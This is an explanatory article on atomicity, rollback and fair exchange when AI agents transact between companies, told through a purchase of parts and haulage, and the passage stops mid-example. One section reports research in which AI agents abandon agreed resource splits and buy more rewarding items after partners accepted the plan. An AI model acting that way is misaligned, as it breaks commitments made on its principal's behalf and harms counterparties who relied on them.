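# Atomicity and rollback when agents transact across organizational boundaries

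## Two-phase commit and its limits between organizations

In computing, an operation is atomic when all of its steps take effect or none does. For example, if a program transferring 50 between bank accounts crashes after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money must not disappear. Inside one organization, a program called a coordinator, whose instructions every database follows, can ensure this even when the steps run on different machines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies are beginning to let their AI agents deal with other companies' agents. Between companies, there is no coordinator that all of them have to obey.

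An agent here is an AI system that negotiates or acts for a person or organization, called its principal, who bears the result. The other side of a deal is the counterparty, which has its own principal and interests.

Suppose a manufacturer gives its buying agent a budget of 1,000 to buy 90 units of a part from a supplier at 10 each and hire a haulier to carry them for 60. Together these cost 960, leaving 40, but neither purchase is useful without the other. If the supplier accepts the order but the haulier is full, the manufacturer has spent 900 on parts it cannot move. If the haulier accepts the booking but the supplier has sold out, the manufacturer has spent 60 on an empty lorry.

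A database engineer would treat the two purchases as one transaction, a group of steps that should succeed or fail together. This all-or-nothing property is called atomicity. If a system has carried out some of the steps and cannot finish the rest, it needs rollback, which restores the state from before the transaction began.

### How two-phase commit works

Suppose first that one company owns the buying department, the warehouse and the lorries, and that each keeps its own database on its own machine. The standard way to make the three change together is two-phase commit. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set it out exactly, and on the example it runs like this:

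1. The budget database sets aside 960, writes that fact to disk and reports to the coordinator that it is prepared. The coordinator sends a "prepare" message to the warehouse database and the haulage database.
2. The warehouse database checks that 90 units are on the shelf and locks them, so that no other order can take them. The haulage database does the same with a lorry. Each writes a durable record of its promise, one that survives a crash, and only then votes yes. Up to this vote either can still refuse.
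3. With three yes votes in hand, the coordinator writes "commit" to its own durable log. The outcome is now fixed, although no other machine has received it yet.
4. The coordinator sends the decision to all three databases. Each makes its change permanent and releases its lock.
5. Each database acknowledges the decision. Once all the acknowledgements are in, the coordinator can discard its record.

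The disk writes matter because a machine must keep to its vote even after it crashes and restarts. A database that lost the record of its yes vote could let the 90 units be sold to someone else while the coordinator was committing the purchase.

Gray and Lamport count 3*N* − 1 messages for *N* participants: one from the first participant to prepare, *N* − 1 "prepare" messages, *N* − 1 votes and *N* decisions. Three databases therefore need eight messages, not counting acknowledgements, and receive the outcome after four message delays. Running the coordinator on the same machine as the budget database saves two of the eight messages.

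Correctness requires that a participant never reverse a commit or an abort, and that no participant commit while another aborts. No participant can therefore commit until all have prepared, which makes most failures easy to recover from. If the haulage database never responds, the coordinator waits for a set time and then tells every participant to abort, and the warehouse puts its 90 units back on sale. Because no goods or money have moved, there is hardly anything to roll back.

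### Blocking

A coordinator failure causes the most trouble. Suppose all three databases have voted yes and the coordinator then stops responding. The warehouse database cannot release the units, because the coordinator may have logged "commit" before it failed, and the budget database may already have committed the payment. It cannot approve the units for shipping either, because the coordinator may have decided to abort.

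Asking the other participants helps only sometimes. If the haulage database has received the decision, it can pass the decision on. If it has not voted yet, the coordinator cannot have committed, and all participants can safely abort. But if all have voted yes and none has received a decision, they cannot determine what the coordinator decided. The 90 units then stay locked until someone repairs the coordinator, so if the warehouse holds 100 units, the next customer can buy only 10.

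A better timeout would not solve this problem. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that no deterministic protocol can satisfy both rules and also guarantee progress if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may fail. Designers had tried to get around the problem by electing a new coordinator when the old one failed, but Gray and Lamport knew of no such scheme with a complete algorithm and a proof. A well-known textbook version, for instance, did not specify what a participant should do on receiving messages from two machines that both claimed to be the current coordinator.

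Paxos Commit spreads the decision over 2*F* + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as *F* + 1 of them work, so with three coordinators the warehouse still learns the decision if one fails. It does not protect against participants that lie or ignore the decision, because it assumes that a failed machine stops rather than taking a wrong action, and that every participant carries out the decision.

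These assumptions are reasonable within one organization, and the repair works there. Google's Spanner database is the standard example. *Consus* (2016), a paper on a related database design, reports that Spanner runs classic two-phase commit and uses the Paxos algorithm to make every participant fault-tolerant. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) often prefers two-phase commit with resilient participants to three-phase commit, which adds a round between the vote and the decision.

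### The argument from scale

Much of the software industry had given up on distributed transactions long before AI agents came into use. Pat Helland's *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007) is the best-known account of why. Helland, then at Amazon, had spent much of his career promoting distributed transactions, but he reported that projects using them failed because they were too slow and fragile. He compared them to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, because developers of large applications were likewise avoiding them.

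The 2017 update of *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* compares a distributed transaction to an aeroplane that needs all of its engines, so that every added engine makes it less dependable. If each machine works 99.9% of the time and machines fail independently, three machines are all working 99.7% of the time, but a thousand are all working only about 37% of the time. Helland had tens or hundreds of thousands of machines in mind.

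His alternative was to keep each atomic transaction on one machine, or one tight cluster, and to connect the machines by messages. For example, a warehouse tentatively reserves stock, and a later message confirms or cancels the reservation. The organizations then manage uncertainty through ordinary business terms, such as reserved stock, time limits and cancellation clauses, instead of database locks.

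This argument about scale is now dated. The 2017 update acknowledges that Spanner offers strong transactions at extremely large scale with excellent availability, though it adds that most developers have no access to anything like it. A purchase with three parties was never a problem of scale anyway, but a second argument of Helland's, about trust, still applies to the manufacturer, the supplier and the haulier.

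### What changes when the participants are separate companies

The supplier and the haulier may instead be independent companies, each with its own agent. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) calls a setting multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have at least one agent and none of them has authority over the others' agents. In such a setting, nobody can settle a disagreement by giving an order, as a manager could inside one company.

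Two-phase commit needs that authority. Once the supplier has voted yes, someone else decides what happens to 90 of its units. In *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside* (2005), Helland called this "a serious ceding of independence" that takes a lot of trust in the coordinating system. He put it more bluntly in *Autonomous Computing (short version)* (2021), where a company guarding its data says "no way am I going to lock up MY database records awaiting YOU". Helland was drawing on a long career, not a survey of what firms do, and he allowed in 2005 that some environments would always be willing to share transactions. Two subsidiaries of one group might be willing, but a supplier that met the manufacturer's agent this morning has little reason to be.

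The companies could agree on a coordinator, as in the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose. Agents announce what they intend to change, and a session coordinator puts all changes in a single order. In the mode recommended for work between organizations, no change takes effect until the coordinator authorizes it. A batch of changes can be all-or-nothing. This suits agents that work on something the coordinator can see and guard, and the demonstrations include code in a shared repository and a family's travel plan. But the 90 units are in the supplier's warehouse, and a coordinator that authorizes their sale cannot make anyone load them.

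#### Waiting as a weapon

Nobody inside one company gains when the warehouse stays locked, but when the transaction spans several companies, somebody might. A rival of the supplier could order the 90 units, collect the yes vote and then never send a decision, leaving the units locked. Plain two-phase commit imposes no penalty for this. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) treats this risk as a central difference between distributed databases and commerce among parties who do not trust each other. Database designers often accept protocols that can block because they care more about never reaching a wrong state, but traders who do not trust each other need assurance that a counterparty cannot trick them into locking up their assets forever or even for a long time.

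A deadline on the supplier's yes vote would limit how long it must hold the units, but on its own a deadline gives up atomicity. If the vote expires at noon while a decision to commit is still on its way, the manufacturer has bought units that the supplier has just released to someone else.

A recent design for agents shows how hard it is to avoid the choice. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, work through the case of an airline whose agent books rooms for stranded passengers. Before the agent accepts a hotel's offer, the airline's system reserves the most that the booking could cost. The hotel then either confirms or closes the offer, once and for good. If neither message arrives, the airline must keep the money reserved, even after the hotel's deadline has passed, because a confirmation may exist and be stuck in transit. Eberhardt and Habiba accept this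 openly as the price of never leaving a confirmed booking without money behind it. (They have specified these rules and explored them in small formal models, but have not built the commercial part of the system.)

Under the same rules, the manufacturer's budget would be subject to blocking even without a coordinator. A new offer is admissible only if its cost, plus money already committed and outstanding reservations, stays within the budget. Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts the supplier's offer of 90 units, reserves 900 from a budget of 1,000, and hears nothing more. If a second supplier offers 90 units at the same price, the total would be 1,800, so the agent has to turn the second supplier down and wait.

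#### Votes that may be false

In two-phase commit, a participant votes yes to report that it can carry out its part of the transaction, but the protocol does not check whether this is true. A supplier with 40 units in stock can vote yes to a larger order in the hope that a delivery arrives in time. A haulier can acknowledge the decision to commit and never send a lorry. Qian and colleagues list incentives to misreport state as one difference between multi-principal settings and ordinary ones. Better record-keeping does not remove these incentives. Eberhardt and Habiba say that their own design does not stop an organization from signing false statements or refusing to perform.

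A dishonest coordinator can do more damage than a dishonest participant. If it tells the supplier that the deal went through and the manufacturer that it did not, the supplier ships the goods and the manufacturer keeps its money. Herlihy and colleagues describe telling parties conflicting outcomes as a way to steal.

Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols can withstand lying participants, but most of them require more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest. With only three parties, all three would have to be honest, so the manufacturer, the supplier and the haulier would get no protection from running such a protocol among themselves. Herlihy and colleagues think it prudent in commerce to assume nothing about how many parties will cheat.

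#### Votes without judgment

When a database votes in classic two-phase commit, it checks whether it holds the right locks and whether its records will survive a crash. Someone else has already decided whether the purchase is a good idea. Herlihy and colleagues argue that trade between strangers needs a separate step in which each party examines what it would receive and give up, and decides whether the exchange is acceptable. Only the manufacturer can judge whether these are the right parts, and a supplier that agreed to a price of 10 yesterday may have a better offer today.

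A "no" in two-phase commit can mean that a machine is down or that a company has changed its mind. Designers who treat the second case as a fault to eliminate misunderstand what the parties are doing. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce all-or-nothing execution on parties who are free to depart from the protocol. They instead offer a weaker guarantee that no party who follows the protocol ends up worse off.

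#### Rollback without authority

An aborted database transaction leaves no trace because one system can restore the old values. An AI agent's actions can be rolled back in the same way, as long as one operator controls everything the agent touches. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) built a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploring, executing and validating. When a cycle fails validation, the system discards its changes to the workspace, keeps the failed attempt out of the agent's memory and tries again. The agent did 10.6% better than the best existing agents on the benchmarks they used. But even their definition guarantees rollback or compensation (a new action that offsets a completed one) only for recoverable effects.

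A company usually cannot reverse a payment to another company by itself. Reid and colleagues use the term cross-boundary irreversibility for this inability to undo an action alone once it has committed across an organizational boundary. Reversal requires the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure in the contract, or a court, all of which work at human speed. For example, if the haulier drops out after the manufacturer has paid the supplier 900, the manufacturer cannot recover the 900 through its own systems.

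### Messages, ledgers and finality

Without a shared coordinator, the parties rely on messages, which can get lost. Suppose the buying agent orders 90 units and receives no reply. Either the order or the reply may have been lost. If the agent sends the order again, the supplier may ship 180 units and bill 1,800. Making requests idempotent prevents this, because repeating an idempotent request has the same effect as making it once. In the usual method, which Helland describes, the recipient remembers which messages it has processed and answers a repeat with its earlier reply, without redoing the work. A unique number for each order, included in every request, is enough for the recipient to recognize repeats.

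A digital signature shows who sent a message. The sender computes it from the message and a private key that only the sender holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Herlihy and colleagues also put a single-use label in each message, so that nobody can copy a signed order and submit it again. A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the message is true or that whoever holds the key had the right to bind the company.

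A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and a message can quote it to identify that exact data. The same data always gives the same hash, and finding different data with the same hash is not feasible. If the supplier changes its price from 10 to 11, the hash of the offer changes too, so an acceptance that quotes the old hash fits only the old offer. A party can also publish the hash of an unpredictable secret now and reveal the secret later, because no one can feasibly work out the secret from its hash.

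A ledger is a shared, tamper-resistant record of who owns what, and a blockchain is one kind. Some ledgers can also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and transfer them by fixed rules. The manufacturer could pay 900 into such a program on terms that both sides have read, since the code is public and gives the same result for everyone who runs it. However, the program cannot directly access anything outside its own ledger. It cannot check whether a lorry has arrived, and it cannot read a second ledger unless someone submits evidence of what is recorded there.

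Finality is the point after which the system that made a settled transfer can no longer reverse it. On a ledger that works like Bitcoin, a longer competing version of the record can displace recent entries, so a transfer becomes harder to reverse as more entries follow it but never becomes fully final. Herlihy and colleagues advise waiting longer when more money is at stake. On a ledger that a known group of validators runs with a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, a certificate with enough signatures is final at once, provided that fewer than a third of the validators cheat. The supplier will want finality before the lorry leaves its yard. After that, if the boxes turn out to be empty, the manufacturer gets the 900 back only if the supplier returns it or someone with power over the supplier makes it pay.

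## What can be guaranteed when any party may cheat

Even two honest companies can fail to close a deal because messages get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Cheating adds a second difficulty that better communication does not remove.

### The two generals problem

In Jim Gray's 1978 version of the problem, two generals want to capture a hill. They win if they march together, but either one is annihilated if he marches alone. They can communicate only by runners, any of whom may get lost. Gray asked for a procedure that lets them march together despite this.

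Suppose the manufacturer will pay only if the supplier is certain to ship, and the supplier will ship only if the manufacturer is certain to pay. The manufacturer sends a message that the deal is on. It cannot tell whether the message arrived, so it waits for a confirmation. The supplier sends one but cannot tell whether that arrived either, so it waits for a confirmation of the confirmation.

If messages can be lost, no protocol can let two companies make a deal and also guarantee that neither goes ahead alone. Suppose one could, and take a case in which both companies go ahead. Say the last message to arrive went from the manufacturer to the supplier. If it had been lost, the manufacturer would have noticed no difference and would still have gone ahead. Because the protocol never lets one company go ahead alone, the supplier would have gone ahead too. The same reasoning applies to each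 earlier message in turn, so both companies would go ahead even if no message had arrived, and therefore without having made a deal.

Halpern and Moses explained the result in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* by proving that whenever the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that if the channel may lose every message, neither general ever attacks under any correct protocol. Allowing a payment and a shipment to happen at different times does not help. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, quote a further result that neither general attacks even if the second only has to attack eventually.

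In practice, companies resend their messages. If a channel loses one message in ten, independently, it will lose all three copies of a message only once in a thousand times. Torabi Dashti and Mauw assume a resilient channel, which eventually delivers every message, and point out that parties whose network fails can still send messages by post. But a resilient channel has no delivery deadline, which is the airline's difficulty in Eberhardt and Habiba's design.

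### Fair exchange

Now suppose that messages arrive but either company may cheat. To keep the exchange digital for now, suppose also that the manufacturer pays with a signed payment order for 900 and the supplier provides a signed release that entitles its holder to collect the 90 units. Each company wants the other's document before handing over its own.

N. Asokan defined what a good protocol for this should achieve. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, give the definition with small changes. Each of two parties starts with an electronic item and a description of what it wants in return. A fair exchange protocol meets three requirements:

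- **Effectiveness.** If both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to abandon the exchange and both items match their descriptions, each party ends up with the other's item.
- **Termination.** A party that follows the protocol eventually reaches a definite end, either success or abort.
- **Fairness.** If a party breaks the protocol or an item does not match its description, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

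Asokan called this strong fairness. Under weak fairness, a cheated party may lose its item but can prove to a court or another arbiter that it behaved correctly.

#### Why two parties cannot achieve it alone

Even and Yacobi in 1980 and Rabin in 1981 independently argued that two parties who do not trust each other cannot exchange fairly without help. In Rabin's version, the companies take turns sending pieces of information. At some point one of them, say the supplier, can reconstruct the payment order while the manufacturer still needs one more message to reconstruct the release. The supplier can stop there and keep both documents. A faster or more reliable network would not help, because the supplier is withholding the message on purpose.

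Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 without assuming any cheating. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe their proof as a reduction of consensus, the problem of getting machines to agree on one value, to fair exchange. In such a reduction, two machines each offer their proposed value as the item to exchange. If the exchange succeeds, both hold both values and can apply the same rule, such as taking the lower one. If it aborts, both use a default. A protocol that guaranteed fair exchange despite unbounded delays and a crash would therefore also guarantee agreement under those conditions, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved impossible.

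Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that neither argument implies the other. A network with guaranteed delivery times would remove Pagnia and Gärtner's obstacle but leave Rabin's in place. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even with such a network, fair exchange has no solution unless all parties trust the same identified process beforehand. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, showed that some kinds of information about which machines have crashed are enough to solve fair exchange but not consensus, while other kinds are enough to solve consensus but not fair exchange. This contradicted what many had believed, that fair exchange was simply the harder problem.

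Without a trusted third party, the companies can still limit the damage by exchanging items gradually, so that whoever cheats gains only a small advantage. If they traded one unit at a time for 10 each, neither could lose more than 10 in any round, but the purchase would take 90 rounds.

### A third party that acts only after a complaint

The problem is easy if both companies trust a third party. They send it their documents, and it checks them and forwards both or neither. However, the third party must then take part in every exchange, which makes it a bottleneck and an attractive target for attackers.

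In optimistic fair exchange, the third party acts only if something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, published the classic design in 1998. It relies on a form of encryption that works like a sealed envelope with a guarantee. Only the third party can open the envelope, but the recipient can check that it contains the right signature. With some preparatory messages left out, the main protocol has four steps:

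1. The manufacturer sends its payment order in encrypted form, with a proof that the contents are valid.
2. The supplier checks the proof and sends its release in the same form.
3. The manufacturer checks that proof and sends the payment order itself.
4. The supplier checks the payment order and sends the release itself.

If all four steps succeed, the third party never learns of the deal. If the first message does not arrive, the supplier can walk away, because it has sent nothing. The other failures have these remedies:

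- **Abort.** If the manufacturer does not receive a valid encrypted release in step 2, it asks the third party to cancel. Unless a party has already asked for a resolution, the third party records the exchange as aborted and never opens either envelope.
- **Resolve, for the supplier.** If the payment order does not arrive in step 3, the supplier deposits its release with the third party, which opens the manufacturer's envelope and gives the supplier the payment order.
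- **Resolve, for the manufacturer.** If the release does not arrive in step 4, the third party opens the supplier's envelope for the manufacturer.

The first valid request settles the outcome, and the third party must answer all later requests consistently with it. If the supplier receives the encrypted payment order and goes straight to the third party without sending the manufacturer anything, it must deposit its release to get the payment order. When the manufacturer then asks for an abort, the third party sends it the release instead. If the manufacturer aborts after receiving the encrypted release, it gains nothing, because the third party will no longer decrypt the release.

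Earlier optimistic protocols used timeouts, which left one party waiting if they were long and exposed the other to cheating if they were short. In the 1998 design, either party can force the exchange to end fairly by contacting the third party, without synchronized clocks.

Asokan and colleagues note that the third party must in principle keep its records of disputed exchanges forever, though in practice it can delete old ones. The third party must also be honest, because if it colluded with the supplier, it could open the payment order and tell the manufacturer that the exchange had been aborted. Asokan also designed protocols that let a wronged party prove such misconduct to a court, but this deters a third party only if it has money or a reputation to lose.

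The third party must also be able either to produce a missing item or to cancel one already delivered. Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a proof that optimistic exchange is impossible if the third party can do neither. The third party can produce a signature by opening an envelope, but a valid signature does not guarantee that the signed item has value. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a validly signed electronic coin that its owner has already spent elsewhere. The supplier has the same problem if it obtains a valid payment order on an empty account.

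### Three properties in place of atomicity

Fair exchange in this form covers two parties. For deals among any number of parties, Herlihy and colleagues replaced atomicity with three properties. They define a party's payoff as the assets it actually receives and gives up. A party is compliant if it follows the protocol and deviating if it does not, whatever the reason.

1. **Safety:** however the protocol runs, every compliant party ends up with a payoff that it considers acceptable.
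2. **Weak liveness:** no asset of a compliant party stays in escrow forever. Escrow here means that a program on a ledger holds the asset until it either passes the asset on or returns it.
3. **Strong liveness:** if all parties comply and are willing to accept their proposed payoffs, all transfers happen.

The third property is needed because a protocol that never transferred anything would satisfy the first two. But a protocol can guarantee the third property only while messages arrive within a known time limit.

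Every party is assumed to accept both the "all" payoff, in which all agreed transfers take place, and the "nothing" payoff, in which none does. Each party may accept others too. For example, a party that expected to make three purchases might accept two if it pays for only two. If a party accepts a payoff, it also accepts any payoff in which it receives more or gives up less.

#### Why nobody can enforce all-or-nothing

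Herlihy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a currency broker, Alice. Bob wants to trade b-coins for c-coins, and Carol wants to trade c-coins for b-coins. Alice takes 101 coins from each and passes on 100 to the other. She already owns both currencies, so she pays out of her own stock to save time. Then a virus infects her system, and she stops communicating with Bob but carries on with Carol. Bob's deadline passes and he gets his b-coins back, so his side of the deal is undone. Carol gives up 101 c-coins and receives 100 b-coins, as agreed.

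This outcome is not all-or-nothing, but only Alice, who broke the protocol, loses, because she has paid Carol without being paid by Bob. Preventing it would require forcing Alice to finish her trade with Bob or stopping her from completing the one with Carol, and nobody has that power over an independent party.

Even if all compliant parties agree on whether a deal went through, a deviating party can change what the deal contains. In a second example, Carol owes Alice 101 coins for theatre tickets but sends 1,001 by mistake, and everyone votes to commit. Alice passes 100 coins on to the theatre owner and keeps a commission of 901 instead of the agreed 1, so she has no reason to object.

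### Which outcomes the three companies would accept

Suppose for now that a program could lock the units, the carriage and the money. The manufacturer expects to pay 900 for the units and 60 for carriage. The supplier and the haulier each care only about their own part.

| Outcome | Manufacturer | Supplier | Haulier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transfers happen | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| No transfers happen | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
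| Units paid for and handed over, no carriage and no haulage fee | Depends | Accepts | Accepts |
| Haulage fee paid, empty lorry, no units | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 900 paid, no units | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Units handed over, no payment for them | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Carriage provided, no haulage fee | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Whether the manufacturer would accept goods without carriage depends on what other transport it can arrange. After paying 900 for the goods, it has 100 left. If another haulier would move them for 80, the outcome is acceptable. If the cheapest alternative costs 150, the manufacturer owns 90 units that it cannot afford to move.

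The manufacturer has to decide before the deal begins whether it would accept goods without transport, and its agent cannot work this out from the two contracts alone. The decision also determines the kind of protocol it needs. If goods without transport are acceptable, the agent can buy the units first and then look for a lorry in a separate exchange. Otherwise, the supplier's units must stay locked until the haulier has also committed, so the supplier has to wait for a company it has no dealings with. Booking and paying for the lorry first does not help, because the manufacturer then risks paying 60 for an empty one.

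The "nothing" outcome can also leave a party worse off than the definition suggests. If the haulier keeps a lorry free on Monday and the deal lapses that evening, no assets have changed hands, but the haulier has lost a day's work. Weak liveness does not prevent this, since it only rules out waiting forever.

Fees are another cost that the definition leaves out. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (Lohr, Skiba and colleagues, 2022) proves that no protocol can protect the party that opens an exchange from a loss if every step has a fee, however small, and the other party can leave at any time. A counterparty that leaves before doing anything has paid no deposit that could compensate the opener. If the counterparty had to pay a deposit first, it would become the opener and face the same risk. The paper's example is FairSwap, a protocol for selling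 data on the Ethereum ledger. At prices in December 2021, a seller paid about 349 dollars to open one exchange, and a buyer who then left paid nothing.

### Physical goods and services

Herlihy and colleagues assume that every transfer of value takes place on a ledger, and they explicitly exclude paper tickets sent by other means. A program on a ledger can hold a payment of 900 and a digital title to 90 units, but it cannot hold the units themselves. If the supplier transfers the title while its warehouse is empty, the ledger will show that all transfers happened, even though the manufacturer has the title but no parts.

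The definition of fair exchange similarly assumes that someone can check whether an item matches its description. Pagnia and colleagues consider this easy for signatures and for widely used software, where a buyer can compare hashes. It is much harder for a promise such as "high performance". Simple checks are also easy to game. If a buyer tests a text by searching for certain keywords, a seller who knows the test can send any text that contains them. A manufacturer that checks only the number and weight of the parts it receives can be cheated in the same way.

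Services are harder still, because a third party usually cannot produce or cancel them. In Pagnia and colleagues' example of a flight, a trustee can cancel the ticket until the customer flies. After that, the failed cancellation at least proves that the customer owes the fare. Similarly, once the lorry has made the journey, nobody can undo the haulier's day of work, and the most it can hope for is its payment of 60.

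One scale ranks fairness on seven levels. At the top, the system restores fairness without further help from the other party. Automatic compensation is two levels lower, because the party receives a substitute for what it wanted. Below that are remedies that need a dispute outside the system, and the bottom level is no fairness at all. If a supplier fails to deliver 90 boxes of parts, a deposit that pays the manufacturer counts as compensation, because the manufacturer still doesn't have the parts. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes a third party with enough leverage over the parties to make them complete the exchange. A decryption key provides that leverage when the parties exchange encrypted signatures, but getting the boxes delivered requires actual power over the supplier.

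Compliance can be hard even when all the assets are digital. In another of Herlihy and colleagues' examples, an attacker drives Alice and Carol offline before they can claim what they are due, and Bob ends up with both the coins and the tickets. Alice and Carol did not act in time, so under the definition they have deviated and the safety property does not protect them. An AI agent that crashed at the wrong moment would lose its protection too. Longer deadlines make such attacks more expensive, and some payment networks use watchtowers, services that act for a party while it is offline.

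### Parties who cheat only when it costs them nothing

All these results concern the worst case, in which a party may cheat even if it gains nothing. Some researchers assume instead that parties are rational, which allows exchanges that the worst case rules out. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a passenger who does not want to pay a taxi driver in advance. She tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the driver half. The driver needs the other half, so he takes her to her destination. The half she kept is useless to her, so she loses nothing by handing it over.

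The torn banknote arrangement fails if the passenger is spiteful, since she loses nothing by keeping her half. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that parties are rational but malicious, and will harm others whenever they can do so without being wronged themselves. It calls a protocol safe if no group of parties can wrong another party without also wronging one of its own members, a standard the torn banknote does not meet.

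Three parties who trade repeatedly can do without the absolutely trusted party that the worst-case results would require. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items indefinitely, and each acts as the intermediary when the other two trade. Charlie could help Alice cheat Bob, but Bob would then stop trading with both of them. Charlie would lose her future trade with Bob and gain nothing, so she refuses if she is rational.

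This depends on the trade having no foreseeable end and on Bob knowing whom to exclude. It also depends on Alice not paying Charlie more than the future trade is worth, a possibility the example leaves out. Herlihy and colleagues reject the assumption that parties are rational, because a party may have aims that nobody else knows about. A foreign power, for example, may be willing to pay to disrupt an economy. A supplier and a haulier that work with the manufacturer every week have much to lose by cheating it. On a public ledger, however, an honest party cannot reliably tell a newcomer from someone who abandoned an earlier trade with it, as Lohr and colleagues point out.

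## How separate agents come to hold the same agreement

An exchange cannot be fair until the parties agree on what they are exchanging. AI agents usually settle this in conversation, which is a poor record of a deal. If the supplier's agent writes "90 units at 10, Monday works", it may mean that the parts will leave the warehouse on Monday or arrive that day, and it may have no authority to promise either. To turn this into a commitment, the companies need one exact text that everyone it binds has confirmed, and a way to reserve the parts and the lorry until then.

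### Agents that agree and then act on different terms

Even when agents reach a clear agreement, they often do not act on it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of AI agents shared a limited stock of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixtures, for example 3 wood and 2 stone for 50 points. In every round, each agent could send up to five messages, and then both submitted their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, both scored zero. The experiment covered 720 games of four rounds each, with every pairing of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

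In the games with the most conflict of interest, talking raised the agents' earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible joint score. But the pairs still asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, although each model could solve the scenarios alone when it had all the information. A language model that labelled the transcripts found abandoned agreements in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds where the pair asked for too much. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new plan when it came to buy, without referring to its own proposal. In other cases an agent noticed a more rewarding purchase after its partner had accepted the plan, and bought that instead.

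Agents abandoned agreements almost as often when they had more information. In 120 further games with one pair of models, where each agent could see the other's projects from the start, misunderstandings about the partner fell from 37.5% to 1.0% of rounds, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The labels behind these figures are rough, since they agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds. Yao and colleagues also did not test the strongest models and could not fully separate forgetting from deliberate defection. Still, a company can guard against its own agent's lapses by keeping the agreed terms outside the conversation, in a record that ordinary software checks against each order before the order is sent.

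### Confirming one exact version

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, propose such a record. A collaboration contract is a shared data record with numbered versions and a list of obligations. Each obligation names who owes what to whom, by when, on what condition and with what evidence. (Whether the record also binds the companies in law is a question for contract law.) For the manufacturer's purchase, the procedure would run like this:

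1. The manufacturer's agent opens a provisional record and invites the supplier's and the haulier's agents.
2. The agents exchange offers until they have a candidate text. The supplier can state that it is able to commit to at least 90 units without revealing its full stock.
3. Software checks the candidate against the budget, the dates, the available capacity and each agent's authority.
4. The system works out which companies must confirm, and in what role. An agent can suggest names but cannot shorten the list.
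5. Each company confirms a hash of the whole candidate, including the parties, terms and obligations. The confirmation also states the version and how long it remains valid.
6. If every confirmation is present and still valid, the system activates the contract in a single write that registers all obligations together. Otherwise, none of them comes into existence.

If anyone changes the text afterwards, the earlier confirmations no longer count. Writing "accept" in the chat has no effect, and neither does silence.

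Somebody has to perform that single write. Wang and colleagues leave this to a coordinator, a shared database, a ledger or a commit service, so the companies still have to agree on whom to trust. But they hand over less control than in two-phase commit, because whoever keeps the record controls its contents while the supplier still controls the 90 units.

A lighter scheme for two parties uses only signatures. In *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026), a draft specification for trade between agents, the seller signs a record of the price, the work and the payment method. The buyer checks the record against its request and countersigns. Either side can cancel before the countersignature, and a payment provider later reads the completed record and moves the money. Messages can still cross. If the seller cancels while the buyer's countersignature is on its way, both may believe they acted in time, and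 they would have to use the order of entries in a log to settle which action counts. If the seller resends a lost message, it also creates a second record for the same order, so the buyer must take care to sign only one.

### Try, then confirm or cancel

Agreeing on a text does not keep the lorry free. While the companies are still confirming, the haulier could sell the same journey to someone else. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, address this with a protocol for web services called try-confirm-cancel:

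1. **Try.** The manufacturer's agent asks the supplier to hold 90 units and the haulier to hold a lorry. Each replies with a web address for the reservation and the time at which it expires.
2. **Confirm.** Once the agent has both reservations, it sends the two addresses to a coordinator, which confirms each one. The coordinator logs the addresses first, so that it can carry on after a crash.
3. **Cancel.** If the haulier has no lorry, the agent can simply do nothing, and the supplier's hold lapses. The agent may also send a cancellation so that the supplier can resell the units sooner, but the outcome does not depend on its arrival.

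Confirming is idempotent, so the coordinator can repeat a confirmation until it gets an answer. The supplier and the haulier do not need to know they are part of a larger deal, because each only takes a reservation. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes the same pattern for the company's own transaction software.

If the coordinator fails, the supplier gets its units back when the hold expires. But the expiry makes atomicity depend on timing, as a deadline on a yes vote does in two-phase commit.

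#### When one hold expires too soon

Suppose the supplier holds the units until 12:00 and the haulier holds the lorry until 11:40. At 11:39 the manufacturer's agent sends both addresses to the coordinator. The supplier's confirmation goes through at once, but the request to the haulier gets lost. The coordinator tries again at 11:41, and the haulier's server returns "404 Not Found" because it released the lorry a minute earlier. The manufacturer has now bought 90 units for 900 but has no transport.

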